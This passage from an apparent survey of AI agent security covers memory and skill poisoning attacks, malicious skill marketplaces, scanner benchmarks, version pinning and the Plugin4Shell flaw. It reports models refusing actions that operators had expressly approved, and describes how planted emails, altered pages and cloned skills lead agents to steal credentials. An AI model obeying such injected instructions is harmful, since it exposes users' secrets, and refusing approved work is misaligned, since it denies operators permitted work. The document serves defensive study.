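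Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign each experience it has completed and ignore any record without a valid signature. This would exclude invented successes that an outsider had placed in the memory. It would not exclude the deployment skill, because the agent really did complete that run and would sign the record itself. A signature shows who wrote an entry, but the operator also needs to know which sources the writer relied on. (Whether a skill's permissions should depend on those sources is a question of who may approve it.)

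### How realistic the attacker's access is

The studies assume very different kinds of access:

| Attack or benchmark | What the outsider must be able to do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues) | Write to the memory and have a trigger phrase appear in the request | Retrieval and the agent's actions |
| MINJA (Dong and colleagues) | Use an agent whose users share a memory | Stored records and later reasoning |
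| MemoryGraft (Srivastava and He) | Supply a document whose code the agent will run | Retrieval |
| SkillJack (Ying and colleagues) | Get a trajectory into the material the agent learns from | Skill selection |
| SkillPoison (Zhang and colleagues) | Choose and annotate the runs the agent learns from | Wrong answers |
| EvoMal (Wu and colleagues) | Publish in a library that the agent consults | Copied code and its execution in a sandbox |
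| MPBench (Dash and colleagues) | Plant text in material the agent reads | Stored content and later behavior |
| MemoryDojo (Yang and colleagues) | Alter one tool result | Storage, retrieval and later behavior |

Torres and colleagues call the access assumed by AgentPoison and MINJA impractical. For MINJA, this depends on the deployment. An outsider can't normally reach a personal assistant's memory by asking the assistant questions, but if an agent serves many customers from one shared memory, each customer can reach it that way. SkillPoison's attacker needs more control than most outsiders have and resembles an employee or supplier who prepares an agent's training examples.

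An attacker needs no special access to send an email. Torres and colleagues tested an attack called GhostWriter, which used only emails and calendar invitations, in 16 scenarios with five memory designs and four models. The assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. That last rate was lowest for ExpeL, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because ExpeL's agent treats its stored trajectories as earlier examples rather than as authoritative facts. Storing experience is therefore not always riskier than storing facts, at least when the planted content is a false fact.

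None of these experiments attacked an agent working for real users, so they do not show how often an outsider's text becomes a skill in practice. Dash and colleagues cite real incidents of memory poisoning involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but the closest evidence on this question is their own test on Hermes, in which the outsider needed only to plant text in the agent's working material. Hermes may save a skill after it works around an error, which is also when an agent is likely to be following advice from a stranger's web page.

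## Finding harmful skills before and during use

An operator can check a skill before adding it to an agent's library and can watch what the agent does after loading it. Either way, the operator has to decide what counts as harmful. Consider three versions of the skill that deploys the booking service:

- *Privileged.* The skill reads the database password from the company's password store, because it can't add a column without it.
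- *Vulnerable.* The skill also writes the password to a log that every employee can read. The author made a mistake, and an outsider who reached the log could exploit it.
- *Malicious.* The skill also sends the password to its author.

If a detector reports every skill that reads a password, it will report all three. The operator should keep the first, repair the second and remove the third, so a warning that a skill is "risky" isn't enough to decide what to do.

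*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill malicious only if it does something harmful, such as stealing credentials, and its implementation points to intentional abuse rather than an accidental bug. Tencent (2026), which helped build the SkillTrustBench collection of test skills, similarly treats flaws such as passwords written into the code as not intentionally harmful, though attackers can exploit them later. Intent is hard to establish from a file, because the author of the malicious deployment skill could describe the outside address as an error-reporting service, and a careless author might really use such a service.

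### Why surveys report such different rates

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, searched 31,132 skills from two marketplaces for 14 suspicious patterns and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of them. The term covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that merely could enable harm, because their method can't reliably tell these apart. A skill counts as vulnerable if it asks for broader permissions than it needs or installs a library without specifying its version. In a sample that over-represented rare problems, 67.4% of security-testing skills counted as vulnerable, although such skills are often meant to probe systems for weaknesses.

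Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills for *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a survey by the security company Snyk. The sample consisted of every skill on ClawHub in early February 2026 and the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. Of these, 534 (13.4%) had at least one critical issue, meaning hidden instructions, malicious code or a suspicious download. After manual review, the researchers confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious, or about one for every seven with a critical issue. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills for the agent OpenClaw, also found that 1.9% were likely malicious.

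Liu, Chen and colleagues applied a stricter standard of proof. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious.

| Survey | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Any of 14 patterns | 26.1% |
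| Liu, Wang and colleagues | A pattern that strongly suggests malicious intent | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | A critical issue | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Suspicious on reading | 4.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Malicious, confirmed by a test run and by hand | 0.16% |

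*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) ran 633 real skills on several agents, and 25.1% of the 2,963 runs reached a point where an attacker's content could have influenced a sensitive operation. This figure is similar to the one in the first row but measures something different. The paper states that reaching such a point does not make a skill malicious.

Different definitions explain most of the gap between 26.1% and 1.9%. They explain less of the gap between 1.9% and 0.16%, because those surveys also covered different marketplaces, and a single attacker can change a marketplace's rate. One actor, who reused a template to impersonate well-known brands, was behind 54.1% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of a campaign that planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the skills there. The rate can also fall quickly. The marketplaces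 removed all 157 skills after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them.

### How often agents follow harmful skills

Screening would matter less if agents ignored the harmful instructions in skills they load. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, added harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used them. They wrote two kinds of instruction:

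- 30 *obvious* ones, which no agent should follow, such as to delete the whole file system.
- 41 *contextual* ones, which are acceptable in some settings. An instruction to copy every edited document to a backup server is fine if the company has approved the server and a leak if a stranger owns it.

These are the results for the obvious instructions:

| Model | Followed in a single run | Followed at least once in five runs |
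|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |

The columns use different subsets of instructions and different judges, so the gap between them is only approximate. A model's capability does not predict its rank well. Haiku 4.5, a small model, followed the fewest obvious instructions in single runs, and GPT-5.2-Codex followed more than twice as many as GPT-5.2.

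The researchers used contextual instructions to test whether an agent takes account of what its operator allows. On average, three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) carried out the instruction in 46.8% of runs when they had no policy on it. A policy that forbade the action lowered the rate to 26.1%. A policy that expressly permitted it should have raised the rate, but the agents complied in only 43.1% of runs, refusing much of what their operator had approved.

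Putting the harmful step in a script instead of the written instructions raised the success rate of contextual attacks from 53.8% to 71.8%. The agent often ran the script without reading it. Running a script unread is a normal result of the skill format, because agents load skills in stages.

In later tests, newer models also followed harmful skills at high rates. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), coding agents followed hand-written harmful skills in 33.3% of 120 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% of 340 runs with GPT-5.4. The researchers tested the two models on different sets of attacks picked from a larger pool, so these rates cannot be used to rank the models or to estimate how often a typical attack succeeds. The paper also reports that the same model weights had resisted all 140 hand-written attacks in a web browser, which shows that resistance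 in one setting may not carry over to another.

*SkillHarm* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 86.3%. Codex agents were the most vulnerable, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate. In many failed attacks, the agent never opened the harmful file, so some of this apparent resistance was due to chance. When only runs in which the agent opened the file were counted, the success rate against Opus 4.7 rose by as much as 32.1%. An agent that gets better at finding and using skills may therefore also carry out more harmful ones.

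### Three kinds of check

A program can search the skill for fixed patterns that suggest harm, such as a known attacker's address or code that reads passwords. This takes seconds and gives the same answer every time. But the program can't judge whether a deployment skill needs the password it reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by methods that only read the files were confirmed as malicious.

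A language model can review a skill by comparing its instructions and scripts with its stated purpose. It can detect that a deployment skill has no reason to contact an unknown server. It can also approve a harmful skill that includes a plausible justification, or flag a legitimate one because it handles passwords. In Skill-Inject, models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the altered ones, but most models still rejected altered skills when the operator had expressly approved the added instruction.

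In a test run, an agent uses the skill in an isolated environment while other software records which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. If the deployment skill sends a fake password to an unknown address, the operator has evidence of what the skill does, not just a suspicion based on its text. A test run covers only the situations the tester sets up.

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of evidence improves detection, using 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. When a model judged only the text of a skill, its F1 score was 0.70. Adding records from a test run raised the score to 0.85, and adding pattern matches as well raised it to 0.89. The complete system found 68 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner, with its optional model switched on, found the same number of malicious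 skills but wrongly flagged 40 benign ones. The scanner ran with a small model (Qwen3-8B), so some of that difference may come from the model and not the method.

### How scanners perform on MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sources, 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners, and a model wrote the other 3,214 to cover 108 combinations of route, behavior and placement. The researchers kept a generated skill only if a test run or a model's reading of the run confirmed the harmful behavior. The benign skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed its security screening.

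These are six of the twelve configurations they tested:

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, patterns and model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, patterns and model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (model) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, patterns only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that use a model find most malicious skills but raise many false alarms. The others raise fewer false alarms but miss most malicious skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate collection of 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, reports the same tradeoff and concludes that reliable detection remains an open problem.

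The ranking changes when only the 703 skills published by real attackers are counted. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, finds 87.9% of these, and Snyk's scanner finds 77.2%. AI-Infra-Guard drops to 74.0%. The real attacks are very similar. Two accounts published 81% of the skills, and 86.6% of the skills tried to get malware onto the user's computer. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these malware skills but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials directly. It therefore works well against the campaigns of early 2026 but poorly against attackers who use other methods.

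The generated skills cover many kinds of attack evenly, but nobody knows how many of these kinds attackers will use. An operator should give more weight to the results on real skills if the goal is to stop current campaigns, and to the full benchmark if they expect a determined attacker.

Guo and colleagues also tried software package scanners and prompt-injection filters, which were built for other purposes. The scanners check mainly code and the filters check mainly text, so each can miss a harmful step that depends on both. Several of these tools found over 95% of the malicious skills, but only by flagging nearly everything, and one flagged all 4,000 benign skills. Combining the two types found more malicious skills, but the false alarms remained.

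### SkillSentry's matched runs

An ordinary test run leaves two questions open. The agent might have done the same thing without the skill, and the test environment might have lacked whatever the harmful step needs. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, describe a system that treats the test as a controlled experiment:

1. **Define the task.** SkillSentry works out from the skill's description, the user's input and the operator's policy what the skill needs to do. A skill can't widen this "capability contract" by asking for more permissions.
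2. **Plan a test.** It reads the files for behavior that might exceed the contract. A model, the critic, discards any plan that the files do not support.
3. **Build two environments.** One contains only what the task needs. The other adds a decoy, such as a fake password that the task does not require.
4. **Run the task four times.** In each environment, the agent does the task once with the skill and once without it, from the same starting state.
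5. **Verify the difference.** A model checks what remains after subtracting everything that also happened without the skill.

For the malicious deployment skill, the four runs might look like this:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary environment | Deploys the service | Deploys the service |
| Environment with a decoy password | Deploys the service | Deploys the service and sends the decoy to a stranger |

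Let E₁ be the set of completed effects with the skill, E₀ the set without it, and K the set of effects that the contract allows. SkillSentry looks for a violation in (E₁ \ E₀) \ K, the effects that the skill caused and the task did not need. In the example, the only such effect is sending the decoy.

SkillSentry counts an effect as proof only if it actually happened, occurs only with the skill, and can be explained by the skill's files. A failed command, an attempt, the agent's own account, or contact with the decoy is not enough. When the evidence is less direct, SkillSentry also reviews whether the task legitimately required the effect. This review can withdraw a finding but never add one. The verdict is "unsafe", "no verified violation" or, if SkillSentry could not test the suspected behavior, "unresolved".

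Li and colleagues compared it with seven scanner configurations. Skill Vetter, one of the strongest, is a set of instructions for a model that inspects the whole package:

| Scanner | SkillTrustBench: found | SkillTrustBench: false alarms | MalSkillBench: found | MalSkillBench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| Skill Vetter on OpenClaw | 97.5% | 49.5% | 98.7% | 3.9% |
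| Cisco, patterns and model | 97.0% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% |
| Cisco, patterns only | 79.1% | 30.5% | 44.7% | 13.1% |

SkillSentry's main advantage is its low rate of false alarms on SkillTrustBench. On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter did slightly better overall than SkillSentry at a fraction of the cost. On a third collection, HarmfulSkillBench, SkillSentry found 99.5% of the harmful skills, Skill Vetter found 89.0%, and Cisco's scanner with a model found only 5.0%. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which collection was used.

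The researchers also tested SkillSentry on harmful skills that other programs had rewritten to disguise their behavior. Its F1 averaged 92.95% across the types of disguise, while the best competing scanner for each type averaged 80.07%. But SkillSentry missed 24% of the harmful skills with one disguise and flagged 18% of the clean skills in the test of another.

Removing the comparison runs raised the system's average false-alarm rate from 3.2% to 10.0%, and removing the check that an effect had happened raised it to 34.1%. Test runs that did not use the skill's files as a guide found only 8% and 4% of the harmful skills on the two benchmarks, because they rarely created the conditions that trigger the harm. Both detection rates are multiples of 4%, so they probably come from small samples.

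Matched runs with and without a skill can prove that it exceeds its stated purpose, which is what an operator most needs to know, but not that anyone intended it to. In one case, a skill's description said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter took this description at face value. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task with and without the skill, without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was used. SkillSentry labelled the skill malicious, but the result would be the same if its author had simply forgotten to write the confirmation step.

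The method is also slow and uses many tokens. On a sample of 200 skills, it took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill, compared with 51 seconds and about 9,000 tokens for Cisco's scanner when run with a model. Guo and colleagues report that the marketplace SkillsMP has 1.6 million skills. Testing them all one at a time would take about six years.

### Why most flagged skills may be harmless

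Malicious skills make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of marketplaces. About half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, as are 285 of the 556 skills used for the public scores on the *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*. A scanner's warnings therefore look more reliable on these benchmarks than they would be in practice.

Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, d the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is then

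P = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. A scanner with a detection rate of d = 90% and a false-positive rate of f = 5% would flag about 68 of those 76, along with about 195 of the other 3,908. Of the 263 flagged skills, 68 would be malicious, or 26%.

The proportion of flagged skills that are malicious depends heavily on p, the share of all skills that are malicious. At the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, only about 3% of the skills a scanner flags would be malicious. During a campaign that fills 20% of a marketplace with malicious skills, 82% of the skills flagged by the same scanner would be malicious.

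Applying the benchmark rates of real scanners to the same 3,984 skills gives these estimates:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 76) | Harmless skills flagged (of 3,908) | Flagged skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed scanner (90%, 5%) | 68 | 195 | 26% |
| Sentry, patterns and model | 75 | 915 | 8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 66 | 606 | 10% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 22 | 80 | 21% |
| VirusTotal | 16 | 4 | 81% |
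| SkillSentry | 72 | 91 | 44% |

Sentry's precision was 80.5% on MalSkillBench and would be about a tenth of that here. The estimate for VirusTotal is probably too pessimistic, because VirusTotal detects far more of the attacks that people have actually published.

### What this means for automatic blocking

A marketplace that automatically blocked every skill flagged by the assumed scanner would block almost three harmless skills for every malicious one. That is worthwhile only if letting a malicious skill through does more than about three times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. A day's delay does little harm to an honest author, so the marketplace can hold every flagged skill automatically. Permanently deleting a skill or banning its author does much more harm, so a person should look at the evidence first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend blocking skills with critical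 findings until someone has reviewed them.

One reviewer could keep up with the new skills that the assumed scanner flags. At 500 uploads a day, about the rate Guo and colleagues report for the major platforms, it would flag about 33, which would take a working day to review at 15 minutes each. But scanning all of SkillsMP at once would produce about 80,000 false alarms.

A scanner that finds 90% of malicious skills would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% for 90% of its automatic blocks to be correct. VirusTotal is the only scanner in the table that meets that rate, but it finds fewer malicious skills on the full benchmark. A second check on the flagged skills is more promising. If both checks found 90% of malicious skills, falsely flagged 5% of safe ones, and made their mistakes independently, 86% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious. But the two checks would probably raise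 false alarms about many of the same skills, such as those that handle passwords for legitimate reasons. Matched runs may suit the second check because they rely on different evidence, and the marketplace would pay for them only on skills that a cheaper scanner had flagged.

### Behavior that depends on later conditions

A reviewer who reads a skill before installation can't see behavior that depends on later conditions, such as the request, the files the agent can access, or responses from outside services. This also applies to skills written without malicious intent, such as the deployment skill that restarts whatever depends on the service.

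Test runs only partly solve this problem, because the tester has to create the condition that triggers the harmful behavior. To check how much their own tests had missed, Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious. In 93.2% of these, they found behavior that had not started during the 60-second test. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold.

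If the sample is representative, the tests missed about 80 attacks of the second kind, about half the 157 they confirmed. The much larger group is harder to interpret because harmless skills can also wait for a condition. The confirmed share of 0.16% is therefore a minimum, and the true figure could be several times higher.

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a test run with no harmful action does not prove that a skill is harmless. SkillSentry reports some of this uncertainty with an "unresolved" verdict, but only when something in the skill's files looked suspicious.

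### Does screening help or give false assurance?

Screening removes some attacks. The marketplaces deleted 157 malicious skills because researchers had looked for them. Passing a scan also lowers the chance that a skill is malicious. With the assumed scanner, that chance falls from 1 in 52 to about 1 in 490, since about 8 of the 3,721 skills that pass are malicious. Attackers who reuse one template hundreds of times are easy to catch once somebody has recognised it.

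Those who worry about false assurance accept that scanners catch some malicious skills, but are concerned about how people behave after a skill passes. If a "scanned" label led users to install ten times as many skills from strangers, they would encounter slightly more malicious skills than before, despite the ninefold improvement. A much smaller increase would cancel the benefit of a weaker scanner. At the rates Snyk's scanner achieved on the full benchmark, 37% more installations would be enough. Nobody seems to have measured how such labels change what users install.

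A clean result from a safety check covers less than users may assume. It applies to one skill and does not cover what that skill can do in combination with others. It also applies only to the files as they were when checked, and a publisher can change them afterward. Marketplace scans do not cover skills that an agent writes for itself. Harm in these skills is also harder to detect, because rewriting harmful experience as a skill can hide signs that were visible in the original record.

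In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits contrasts public marketplaces with channels that control where skills come from and who may approve them. It thinks such controls can plausibly keep malicious skills out, whereas fake skills have flooded the marketplaces. A company that needs 20 skills can choose their sources and read each one, but this is less realistic for an individual who wants to try something new from a marketplace of 1.6 million skills.

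Screening works best when the operator also limits what a harmful skill can do if screening misses it. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill as untrusted, giving it only the permissions its job requires, and requiring context-aware authorisation before any action with outside effects. A check on each tool call can enforce these limits while the skill runs. If the agent that deploys the booking service can send data only to the company's own servers, a malicious skill that passed every scan still can't send the database password directly to its author.

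## Keeping track of which version was approved

Suppose a reviewer reads and approves the deployment skill on Monday, and the agent uses it on Friday to release the payments service. The approval helps only if the agent runs the version the reviewer read.

Programmers have long had the same problem with the packages of code that they download from one another. They solve it with four tools:

- A *version* is a label, such as 1.4, that an author gives to a release. The author may be able to attach the same label to different files later.
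- A *content hash* is a short string that a program computes from the files. The same files always give the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3.
- *Pinning* fixes an installed skill or plugin to one exact reviewed version.
- A *lockfile* is a list of everything that an installer has installed. If it includes a hash for each item, the next installation can check that it received the same files.

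Skills mostly lack these protections. *skills registry threat models* (2026), which compares skill marketplaces with older package registries, reports that a skill's "version" tends to be whatever its author's Git project contains when the agent fetches it. A few skill loaders let the user choose a commit (a saved state of the project, identified by a hash), but fewer record which commit they installed. Lockfiles, where they exist, typically list names and version numbers but no hashes.

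### What an approval can cover

The deployment skill relies on more than the files in its own folder:

| What the agent uses | Example | Who can change it | What can keep it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | The script that restarts the service | The author, or an agent that edits skills | A hash of the whole folder |
| Packages the skill installs | The cluster's client program | The package's author | A lockfile with a hash for each package |
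| Pages the skill reads as it runs | The cluster's online documentation | The page's owner | A saved copy, or a check at every run |

A hash of the folder covers the line that installs the client program, but not the program itself. Marketplace scanners usually check whether the skill's list of packages suits its purpose, without inspecting the packages.

Live services are even harder to pin to an approved version. In its August 2026 guide to securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat warns that the operator of an outside tool server can change what the server returns without a commit, a review or an automated test.

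### A harmless skill and a page that changed

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how a page can change after a review. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and the traces the experiment left on GitHub. AIR wrote a skill for building a brand's web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained no malicious code, but it told the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside page. AIR controlled that page, which appeared to belong to Stitch.

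A public marketplace accepted the skill, and AIR promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. After the skill passed its scans, AIR changed the page. The new instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address.

According to AIR, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and every scanner the firm tried rated it safe (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). Hoppe found the proposal to add the skill, the review and the skill file, which was still online in September. These confirm the method but not the number of agents. AIR sells security products, so it benefits from reporting a large number. AIR's later report, *Plugin4Shell*, says the firm "seized control of" the agents, but the firm collected only email addresses, so the phrase describes what it could have done.

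Pinning would not have helped here, because the skill's files and their hash stayed the same when AIR changed the page. An operator could make the approval cover the page by saving a copy in the skill's folder, where the hash would include it, but the copy would go out of date when the real documentation changed. The operator could instead store a hash of the page and stop the agent whenever the hash changes, but many harmless edits would also stop the agent.

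### Clones that turned malicious

Pinning does help when an attacker changes the skill's own files. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign that researchers at Zenity Labs had found on the marketplace Skills.sh. The attackers published copies of existing skills under similar names. The copies did nothing malicious until they had gathered a solid number of downloads, when the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and access keys.

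One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure counts installations rather than people, and Zenity could not say how many users the attack had harmed. On some marketplaces, publishers can also easily inflate install counts with anonymous downloads.

A user who had pinned a harmless early release with a hash check would have kept that release. But many loaders update skills automatically when they start. According to *skills registry threat models*, these loaders usually don't ask for approval again, even if the new version requires a password or key that the old one did not. Someone who approved a skill with no access to passwords could therefore end up with one that reads them.

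Microsoft and Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, removed the skills that Zenity identified. Users who had already installed them still had to delete their own copies.

### Naming a version and verifying it

Even a pinned skill is safe only if the agent checks what it receives. On September 17, 2026, AIR reported a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in how four coding agents handled pinned plugins. A plugin can package skills with connections to outside tools. A marketplace can pin each plugin to a reviewed commit, and the agent should then install exactly that commit.

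Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while it reported a clean installation of the pinned commit. The person in control could be a dishonest author, someone who had stolen the author's account, or a new owner of the project.

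An agent names a version when it requests files by the hash of those the reviewer approved, but it may still install whatever arrives. To verify the version, the agent must compute the hash of the files it receives and install them only if that hash matches the approved one. Constantin describes this missing check as one line of code. A marketplace cannot fully make up for the missing check, because the agent fetches the files itself.

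Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on September 27:

| Product | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 (June 16) | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix on June 17 |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes the check, and AIR verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no announcement of a fix |
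| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users and told AIR that it would not fix the flaw |

It is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed in Copilot. The late-November entries in Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) don't list a fix, but neither did the release notes for the repaired version of Claude Code, so Copilot may have been fixed without an announcement. Copilot's documentation had described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes in the project, so users had no reason to suspect a problem.

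AIR says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable and that attackers could exploit it without any action from users who already had a plugin installed. The figure refers to agents that could have been attacked, not to actual attacks.

Red Hat's guide conflicts with part of this account, stating that Claude Code plugins have no version pinning or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetches the newest code. Both accounts may be partly right, because a pin is an optional entry in a marketplace's catalog, and a plugin without one would behave as Red Hat describes.

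Checking the hash only at installation also misses later changes. Hermes and OpenClaw can both edit their stored skills, and so can another program with access to the folder. An agent would have to compare the hash each time it loads a skill to confirm that the text is still the version a reviewer approved. Even then, a matching hash doesn't show that the reviewer was right to approve it.

### What package managers and Agent Plugins 1.0 provide

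Package managers, the programs that install and update code packages, already have most of the necessary tools. Those for Go, JavaScript and Rust store a hash for every package. Go also keeps a public log that lets a user's computer detect whether a published version has changed. According to Red Hat, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages support signed provenance, which records how a package was built and by whom.

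The Agent Plugins 1.0 specification, which appeared on August 6, 2026, does much less. Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it as a shared format for packaging skills and tool connections so that different agents can load them.

| Feature | Established package managers | Most skill loaders | Agent Plugins 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version label | Yes | Often just the newest code | Optional |
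| Hash of what the user installed | Yes | Rarely | Not defined |
| Way to withdraw one bad version | Yes | Often only removes the listing | Not defined |
| Waiting period before new versions spread | In some | Not yet common | Not defined |

An agent may use the optional version label to look for updates. The specification allows ten fields at the top level of a plugin's description file, and none holds a hash or signature. If an author adds such a field there, the agent must report and ignore it.

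Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend this narrow scope by arguing that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. They work at Google, which joined the project when the specification appeared. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, likewise leaves updates, signatures and provenance to each product.

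Plugin4Shell is a reason to doubt that approach. Four products each handled pins in their own way, and all four omitted the same check. A shared rule requiring agents to verify every pinned plugin before loading it would still let companies design their own approval screens.

A hash field in the plugin itself would add little protection, because anyone who could replace the plugin's files could also replace the hash. The approved hash must be stored where the plugin's author cannot change it, such as in the marketplace's catalog or the user's lockfile. For now, companies can block particular plugins or restrict installation to approved marketplaces, using settings described in GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026).

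### Pinning or updating

Pinning preserves the text that somebody checked, but that text can become wrong as the systems around it change. An update may correct the text or introduce an attack, and the version number does not show which.

Plugin4Shell shows that pinning can block a security fix. A company that had pinned Claude Code itself to a version from early June would have kept the flaw, and the release notes listed no security reason to update. A company with automatic updates would have had the fix about three months before AIR published its report. But automatic updates also delivered the malicious code to users of the cloned skills on Skills.sh.

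Some package managers make users wait 24 to 72 hours before they receive a new version. This helps if someone else finds a problem with the version during the wait. It also delays urgent fixes, and it would not have stopped AIR's experiment, because the skill had no new version.

An operator can also keep each skill pinned and have a person read the changes before accepting an update. If a company has 20 skills that each change once a month, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take five hours a month. This seems reasonable for skills that can delete data, spend money or publish something. A skill that only formats text can probably update automatically if it has no other permissions.

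Pinned skills also need a regular check for drift. If the check fails, the agent should stop using the skill until someone has reviewed a correction. Automatically installing the newest version instead would remove the protection the pin was meant to provide.

### Withdrawing what an agent learned from a bad record

A skill that an agent writes itself has no publisher to issue versions, and the agent can change it after any task. To keep track of such skills, the system needs to do four things:

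1. Save a snapshot of the complete skill, with its hash, at every change.
2. Link each snapshot to the task records and earlier skills from which the agent made it, and link each task record to the skills that the agent used.
3. Allow *rollback*, a return to an earlier snapshot.
4. Allow *withdrawal*, which takes everything derived from a bad record out of use.

Suppose the agent follows the false troubleshooting page while deploying the booking service and sends a diagnostic file to an outsider. It then uses the record of this task, R1, to write two skills, Deploy 1 and Diagnose 1. Three weeks later it uses Deploy 1 to release the payments service, which produces a second record, R2. The payments service starts slowly, so the agent lengthens the waiting time in the skill and saves the new version as Deploy 2.

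The operator then discovers that the page was false. These are four possible responses:

| Response | Active skills still derived from R1 |
|---|---|
| Delete R1 | Deploy 2 and Diagnose 1 |
| Delete R1 and roll Deploy back by one version | Deploy 1 and Diagnose 1 |
| Remove the two versions written directly from R1 | Deploy 2 |
| Withdraw everything derived from R1 | None |

Deleting only the record leaves the skills in place, as in the SkillJack experiment. Rolling back one version doesn't remove the harmful step, because it was in Deploy from the beginning.

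The operator also has to withdraw R2. The agent was following Deploy 1 when it produced that record, so R2 contains the harmful step too, and the agent could relearn the step from it. If D(r) is the set of everything reachable from a record r by following the links forward, then D(R1) = {Deploy 1, Diagnose 1, R2, Deploy 2}. A system that linked skills to records, but not records to the skills used to produce them, would miss R2.

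Withdrawing the whole set also removes useful work. The longer waiting time in Deploy 2 is harmless, and Diagnose 1 may not contain the bad step. Suspending these items is therefore better than deleting them, because a reviewer can then restore what is sound.

In a large library, the set of items affected by one bad record could become unmanageable. If every item contributes to two new ones, the record could affect 1,024 items in the tenth round alone, though overlaps would reduce that number. Linking each step to its sources would narrow the search for affected items, but a model could easily lose those links when it merges and rewords steps. The software should record what the agent had in its context when it wrote the skill, because the agent's own account may omit a source.

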